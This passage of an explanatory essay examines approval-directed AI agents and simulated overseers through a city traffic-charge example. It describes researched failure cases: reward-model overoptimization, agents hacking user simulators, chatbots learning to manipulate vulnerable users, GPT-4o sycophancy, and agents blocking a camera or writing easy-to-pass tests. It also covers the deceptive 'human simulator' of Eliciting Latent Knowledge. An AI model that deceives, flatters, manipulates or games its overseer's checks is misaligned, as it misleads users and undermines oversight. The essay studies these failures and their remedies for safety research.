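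The third step requires the agent to predict correctly what the overseer thinks of resisting correction. Christiano expects even a fairly weak system to learn that people dislike losing control, and an unsure system can ask. The fourth step is more doubtful, because an agent that picks whichever of many actions has the highest predicted rating will tend to pick one it has overrated.

One objection is that predicting a person well may itself take goal-directed reasoning. The agent might choose its calculations, or seek more data, to make its predictions more accurate. Christiano answers by applying the same rule inside the agent, so that it performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of it. The rule can't apply to every instruction the computer executes, because estimating approval takes instructions too. He replies that the lowest-level steps just follow the program, as they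 do in a goal-directed system.

The reply shows that the design is coherent, but not that training would produce it. Developers who reward accurate predictions can see whether a prediction was right, but not why the system chose the calculations that produced it.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

An agent that chose actions for their final outcomes would have to predict what each action leads to over several years, and then how the overseer would rate the result. An agent that chooses its next action by how the overseer would rate that action can leave much of this forecasting to the overseer. If it is considering whether to send the draft charge to the police for comment, it only has to predict whether the committee would find this sensible, not what the police will say or how much traffic there will be in 2030.

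In return, the agent gives up any action whose merits the overseer cannot recognise. Christiano notes that in chess it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist. An agent that followed majority opinion in Stockholm in 2005 would have advised against the congestion charge, which 68% supported six years later.

A few hours of thought might not have closed that gap. Belief in the benefits explains little of the later rise in approval, so an accurate traffic forecast might not have persuaded many residents in 2005. An overseer who knew how opinion had shifted in other cities could have foreseen the rise, but would still have had to decide whether later approval was enough reason to go ahead.

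### An imagined overseer

Christiano hoped to build such agents by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which alternates between giving AI assistants to a human and training a new model to imitate the assisted human. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks this method would not work well, but he defends the idea of approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

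Abram Demski argues that it matters when the overseer judges. If a system maximises the score that its overseer will give in the future, it can raise that score by deceiving the overseer. If it instead evaluates each plan by the overseer's present standards before acting, a plan to deceive the overseer scores badly, because the overseer does not want to be deceived.

Demski saw two obstacles. A capable system may consider billions of plans, far too many for people to judge, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and that substitute may differ from the overseer. The substitute is also limited by what the overseer knows, so it cannot judge a plan that depends on science nobody has discovered yet.

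Byrnes compares the mechanism to human pride. A woman who prides herself on her honesty may want the approval of someone she admires for being honest. She could win it by a trick, but as soon as she thinks of the trick, she imagines that person's disapproval and dislikes the plan. Byrnes concludes that the mechanism is compatible with general intelligence, since some people already work this way. He says he does not know whether it leads to safe AI, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says his newer ideas badly need scrutiny.

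The woman's imagined judge can be a very rough model. If she knows only that the person hates lying, she can reject a dishonest plan, but she can't tell whether they would prefer a charge of €5 or €10. A crude model of an overseer might therefore be enough to rule out a whole class of plans but not to choose well among the rest.

One reader of Byrnes's post objected that nothing corrects an imagined overseer whose approval drifts away from what is good. Byrnes answered that he was studying how such motives work and had no plan for building a safe system. Developers could partly correct the drift by having the real overseer judge a random sample of plans, but the sample may miss the rare plans where the error is dangerous.

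Another reader worried that an AI system might come to seek the approval of its own copies instead of people's. To partly remedy the overseer's ignorance, the same reader suggested rewarding the system for explaining its plans until the simulated overseer understands them. The system must have built any new concept from other concepts, which should be easier to explain. But the overseer's approval would then depend on whether the explanation is honest.

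### When the overseer is a whole city

If the council leaves the decision to its residents, the system has to predict many people's approval and combine the predictions. The rule for combining them determines which errors matter.

The five residents from the first section rated the charge 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and their simulated counterparts rated it 5, 3, 4, 3 and 5. If the city compares the number of supporters (5 or more) with the number of opponents (3 or less), both sets of ratings give a two-to-two tie. The simulation wrongly makes Nadia a supporter and Tomasz an opponent, but these errors cancel out. If the city instead judges the charge by its strongest objection, the lowest real rating is Nadia's 1 and the lowest simulated rating is 3, so the simulation misses an objection that might have stopped the plan.

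Under majority rule, most prediction errors don't change the outcome. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) points out that when each simulated voter casts one vote, a change in that voter's predicted probability matters only if it crosses 50%. A drop from 51% to 49% therefore changes the vote, but a drop from 90% to 60% does not. An error in the predicted total likewise matters only if it crosses 50%. If actual support is 68%, a forecast that is 15 points too low still gives the correct winner, but if support is 53%, a forecast that is 4 points too low gives the wrong one.

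*General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of about 330,000 American voters. It matched the actual winner in 47 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), one more than an earlier simulation, but with vote-share errors about twice as large.

A rule based on the strongest objection is sensitive to false objections as well as missed ones. If a model simulates 10,000 residents and wrongly gives one in a thousand the lowest score, it will produce about ten false objections, and no plan is likely to pass. The city could use the simulation to find likely objectors and then ask them whether they object.

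Other rules give each group influence in proportion to its size. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested two of them on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose projects for a public budget. One, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters' parts can pay for it. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

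The simulated ballots matched individual ballots poorly. Even so, the simulated and real results agreed on 69.9% of comparisons between projects under the two proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes agreement easier, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. A plausible reason is that a group of like-minded voters keeps its share of the budget even if the model mixes up who wants what within the group.

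Some researchers want chatbots to use simulated people in a similar way. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model asked a moral or political question consult simulated members of a suitable population and show the user whom it consulted. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out how to choose a few of these simulated people fairly. If the model presents ten answers, a group that makes up 20% of the population has a claim to two of them. This means that if everyone in the group would give the same omitted answer a rating of t or higher, at least two of the ten chosen answers must each get t or higher from at least one member of the group.

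They prove that a random sample can stand in for the population, with a somewhat weaker guarantee, if its size is

n = ln(2 × k × N / δ) / (2ε²)

Here N is the population, k the number of answers, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε the extra share of the population a group needs before the guarantee applies. With ten answers, a δ of 5% and an ε of 3%, a city of 100,000 needs about 9,700 simulated people and a world of 8 billion about 16,000. (The paper gives roughly 9,000 for the world, which matches an ε of 4%.)

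The guarantee also weakens when the simulations are inaccurate. Kraiczy and colleagues measure disagreement as the angle between a person's view and an answer. Suppose everyone in a group is within 10° of an omitted answer. If the whole population is simulated perfectly, each answer in the group's share of the chosen answers must be within 10° of at least one member. If each simulated person can be up to 20° away from the real one, the guaranteed limit rises to 10 + 2 × 20 = 50°. Nobody knows how far the simulated people are from the real ones, because the experiments compared the chosen answers only with other simulated answers.

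The method also failed more often when it had to choose more answers, perhaps because smaller groups then have a claim to one, and prediction errors affect smaller groups more. With ten answers, Nadia and other night-shift workers have a claim to one only if they make up at least 10% of the city. If they make up 2%, the council would need fifty answers to give them a claim, and would have to accurately simulate a group that small.

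## Choosing the plan with the highest predicted approval

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 versions of the driving charge, predicts how the transport committee would score each one out of 100, and recommends the draft with the highest predicted score. The committee's true scores would average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The prediction errors are random and unrelated to the true scores, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10.

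The predicted scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning draft has a predicted score of about 78. Most of its lead is luck. The true scores have a variance of 25 and the errors a variance of 100, so only a fifth of the lead is real:

expected true score = 50 + 25 / (25 + 100) × (78 − 50) = 56

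The prediction for the winner is 22 points too high, although the predictions as a whole have no bias. A draft is more likely to win if the system has overrated it. The gap grows with the number of drafts:

| Drafts compared | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true score | True score of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 67 | 53 | 58 |
| 100 | 78 | 56 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 57 | 66 |
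| 10,000 | 93 | 59 | 69 |

In this example, searching disappoints but does no harm, because the winning draft is still better than a random one. If the officials know the two variances, they can also correct the 78 to 56. The system still recommends the same draft, because the correction doesn't change the order.

The search can fail in at least three ways, each needing a different remedy. The system may predict the committee's score wrongly. It may predict the score correctly, but the committee may misunderstand what the plan does. Or the committee may give the plan a high score because the plan has changed the committee.

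### Plans unlike any the model has seen

Assuming that the errors are equally large for every draft is optimistic, because the system learned from the committee's ratings of ordinary schemes and a wide search will also find strange ones. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has an odd feature that makes the system predict a score of 99 when the committee would give 20. Such drafts add only 0.08 points to the average error, and a test on 100 random drafts has a 90% chance of including none of them.

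However, the search will pick an odd draft whenever there is one. The chance of having one is 1% with 10 drafts, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The winner's true score averages 53, 52 and 34, respectively, so beyond some number of drafts, searching gives a worse result than choosing at random.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of rise and fall with models from the GPT-3 era. Developers train chatbots with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on up to 90,000 of its choices. They generated many answers to each prompt, picked the one a small model scored highest, and checked how the large model scored it.

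With more answers to choose from, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The large model's score, measured from its starting level, followed the formula

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α reflects the initial benefit of searching and β the damage from searching too far. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

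According to the formula, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero when d is twice that, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 drafts, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. Someone comparing drafts by hand would stay far below that number, but a program might not.

Random errors like those in the first example can reduce the gain but cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

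Later research found the same problem in some training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula describes these methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional preference data helps by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%.

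### Agents trained on simulated people

Developers often train AI agents in conversations with simulated users, because real users are slow and expensive. This training is also a search, since it reinforces whatever behavior scores highly with the simulator. Several studies from 2026 compare the results with how real people behave.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users. Training against a language model instructed to play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this trained version to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fitted to real users' messages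 won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained version.

The damage can also develop during training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent against a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's performance stayed high with that simulator, but with a simulator built on another model, its performance on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The paper calls this user-simulator hacking. An agent trained against more varied replies held up better, though the paper did not test either agent with people.

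In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They stayed polite, seldom complained and gave all the details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

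The simulators' ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again, but slightly underrated the agent's task completion, so no single correction would fix all three ratings. The benchmark's automatic check couldn't replace human ratings either, because people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

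The errors also differ between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates with real and simulated customers at six levels of difficulty. The rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A city that tested its planning system on simulated residents could therefore overlook problems that affect some residents much more than others.

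Their results may also contain the selection error calculated above. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. The researchers had picked these tasks for those failures, some of which were probably bad luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since an agent with a 31% chance of success fails five times in a row only 16% of the time.

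Making the simulated users less helpful does not automatically solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained some agents with strong simulated users and others with weak ones. In one comparison, switching from strong to weak users reduced performance less for the agents trained with weak users, but only because those agents had performed worse with strong users.

### A correct prediction about a misinformed overseer

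Suppose one draft of the charge would push traffic out of the centre and into side streets that have no sensors. The committee will see only the figures for the centre and give the draft 80 out of 100. If the system predicts 80, its prediction is exactly right, and a more detailed model of the committee would not improve it. The committee lacks information about traffic in the side streets, which the system's traffic model may already contain.

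*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond while its owner watches through a camera. A plan in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera would look like a success. The owner could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people know the answer. Training might produce a system that reports what its own model of the vault implies, or it might produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

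Both give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly, so the training cases cannot distinguish them. They differ when the camera is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They note that their own experiment cannot capture this failure, because it treats the large reward model's score as the truth.

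OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on April 25, 2025, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. The trial accurately measured users' immediate approval, but someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up and regret it later.

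### Plans that change the overseer

Suppose the plan begins with six months of private conversations between a chatbot and each committee member. The members may end up with accurate beliefs about traffic but care less about the shopkeepers who object. If the system correctly predicts that they will then rate the charge 90, the plan is part of the reason the rating is high.

Training for approval can encourage this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), chatbots trained on positive feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots could learn to recognise those users and treat everyone else normally, so a check on average conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated,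 the experiment shows what training rewards but doesn't measure how often real people would give in.

Experiments with real people show that AI can shift opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against the user's view whenever an economic policy came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

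If this holds for other topics, a system that searches for approval would gain far more from open persuasion than from hints. That would help the committee, which can notice and forbid open persuasion. But one experiment on one policy cannot rule out other covert methods, such as choosing which facts go into a briefing.

The committee can't reject every plan that changes its mind, since an accurate traffic report may do that too. It also can't rely on its later satisfaction, which may reflect status quo bias more than the plan's merits, as in Stockholm. Christiano applied the same point to whole societies in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A society that has gone down a bad path is "by construction now happy with where you are", and there is no one outside it to point out the mistake.

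### Asking people before acting

The simplest remedy for wrong predictions is to have the committee score the most promising drafts itself. In the example with 100 drafts, suppose the members read the ten with the highest predictions and choose their favourite. Its true score will average about 61, compared with 56 for the draft with the highest prediction and 63 for the best of all 100. If they read ten random drafts instead, their favourite would average about 58. So the simulation is useful for making a shortlist even though the score it predicts for the winner is badly wrong.

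Consulting the committee takes its members' time, so an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day cannot ask about each one. For agent testing, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers can also collect new ratings during training, so that the reward model learns about the unusual answers the system has started to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the true score by an amount proportional to ln k, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred.

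People can also rate dangerous plans without anyone carrying them out. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a world model of a driving game on recorded drives. A person then drove inside the world model for a few minutes and was free to leave the road. People compared pairs of clips from these imagined drives and gave reasons for their choices, such as that one car had gone onto the grass. The agent used the resulting reward model to plan its driving in the actual game. Their reasons could make the agent safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or made it less safe in another way. A committee could rate simulated disasters in the same way, but only those the simulation can produce.

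None of this helps if the committee is misinformed, because even when asked in person, it will give a high score to the draft that fills the side streets. It is also too late to ask people if the plan has already changed them.

### Penalising uncertainty and limiting the search

If the system knows which predictions are shaky, it can trust them less. Suppose it predicts 60 for a conventional draft, with a typical error of 2, and 75 for an unusual one, with a typical error of 10. The correction from the first example turns these into

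- 50 + 25 / (25 + 4) × 10 = 58.6 for the conventional draft
- 50 + 25 / (25 + 100) × 25 = 55 for the unusual one

The system should now recommend the conventional draft, but it will sometimes reject a new idea that people would have liked. The method also fails when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, as with the odd draft that it rates 99. Developers can train several reward models and distrust plans that the models rate differently, and Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduce the damage. But models trained on similar data may all overrate the same plan, just as language models tend to make similar mistakes about public opinion.

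Limiting how many plans are compared doesn't require estimating uncertainty. In the example with one odd draft in 1,000, comparing 10 drafts instead of 1,000 raises the winner's true score from 34 to 53. If there were no odd drafts, the same limit would lower it from 57 to 53. The right limit depends on the data, and under Aouad and colleagues' upper bound, searching through many more plans than there are relevant comparisons in the training data brings little benefit.

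Many developers limit the search by penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, although they suspected the result depended on their settings.

A smaller search is also less likely to find a rare plan that misleads or manipulates the committee, but it offers little protection if such plans are common. If one draft in five looks better because it hides traffic in the side streets, a search of ten drafts will probably include at least one.

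### Approving steps in advance

Some plans work by influencing a later judgement. For example, the system may write the committee a briefing before asking it to vote. Suppose a balanced briefing leads to a score of 60 and a one-sided briefing to a score of 90. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier steps with later rewards, so it trains the system to write one-sided briefings.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods value a step differently:

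- Ordinary training: immediate reward + the later rewards that the step brings about
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's judgement, made now, of how useful the step will be

If the overseer gives a briefing a low rating because it is one-sided, the system gains nothing from the later vote. Approval-directed agents follow the same principle. The overseer may still think far ahead, but the system does not learn from what happens later.

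In one of the MONA experiments, a program that moves boxes in view of a camera can earn extra reward by blocking the camera with a box. Ordinary training taught it to do this, but training with MONA did not. In another experiment, a language model writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.

MONA is the most direct remedy for plans that change the overseer over several steps, and it also covers plans that tamper with the overseer's information, such as blocking the camera. It cannot stop an individual step that already looks good to a misinformed overseer, and it doesn't correct wrong predictions. Like approval-directed agents, a system trained with MONA never learns useful strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee.

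### Rating after simulated consequences

Developers can help misinformed overseers by showing them what would happen before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Suppose a shop's chatbot claims that a television has a feature the customer needs. If asked right after the conversation, the customer rates the chatbot highly. With hindsight simulation, the customer rates it only after seeing a simulated outcome in which they buy the television and discover that the feature is missing.

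In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, training on hindsight ratings produced more helpful assistants than training on immediate ratings, including in evaluations by people. Under hindsight training, an assistant can't raise its rating just by making the user expect a better outcome. Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that this training can help even when the outcomes come from the AI system's own world model.

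For the driving charge, the committee would see the simulated traffic in the side streets before scoring the draft. This requires much more of the world model than predicting a first impression, because the simulation has to include whatever might change the committee's judgement. If the traffic model also leaves out the side streets, the committee remains misinformed and may become more confident.

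*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a broader version. A language model predicts a chain of events that could follow from a piece of advice, such as a change in employment. It then identifies the groups that would be affected and describes their likely concerns, and the model that gave the advice revises it. The revised answers won most comparisons on safety tests. The framework is a proof of concept, and it has the same weaknesses as simulated respondents because a language model supplies both the events and the concerns.

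Judging a plan in hindsight still leaves the problem that the overseer may have changed. If the simulation runs for three years and then predicts the committee's score, that score will reflect the effects of habit and persuasion. The present committee should therefore judge the simulated consequences by its current standards.

### Would better simulators solve the problem?

There is a good case that better simulators will make wrong predictions less harmful. If the typical error in the first example fell from 10 points to 5, the draft chosen from 100 would have a predicted score of 68 and a true score of 59, so the gap would shrink from 22 points to 9. With errors of this regular kind, the system would have to compare billions of drafts before the gap grew back to 22 points.

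Simulators can improve a great deal when they learn from real behaviour. Suh and colleagues found that enlarging a simulator fitted to real messages produced better assistants, while using a larger model to play the user made no clear difference. *OdysSim* (2026) presents a small, purpose-built simulator that scores 93.2 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' measure of how customers react to the agent. Different groups of people score 93.5 when compared with one another. Some of the most capable general assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the weakest simulators in that study. More human data therefore seems more likely to improve simulators than more capable chatbots.

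Improving the simulator is less effective against rare, large errors. If a better simulator made them ten times rarer, a search through ten times as many drafts would be about as likely to find one. Cheaper computing makes larger searches easier, so the simulator would have to keep improving to keep the risk constant.

When the overseer is misinformed, a more accurate simulator of the overseer does not help and may do harm. It would predict which omissions the overseer will fail to notice, so the search could select a misleading summary because it wins more approval. A crude simulator might predict the same approval for misleading and honest summaries, in which case the search would not favor the misleading one. A better model of the plan's consequences would help, provided there is also some way to get the system to report them truthfully.

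The same applies to plans that change people. A model that perfectly simulated how each member would respond to each argument could be used to persuade them very effectively. Current tests might not reveal this problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users for agents to practice with, then tests the agents on nine other simulated users. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the results with people, and it does not measure users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

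A good simulator could still help if developers used it to compare different kinds of approval instead of maximising one. For each draft, the system could predict the score the committee would give today, the score it would give today if it knew the consequences, and the score it would give after living with the plan. Suppose these are 80, 40 and 85. The drop to 40 means the draft scores 80 only because the members don't know its consequences. The rise to 85 means living with the plan would change their minds, and they can ask how before they vote.
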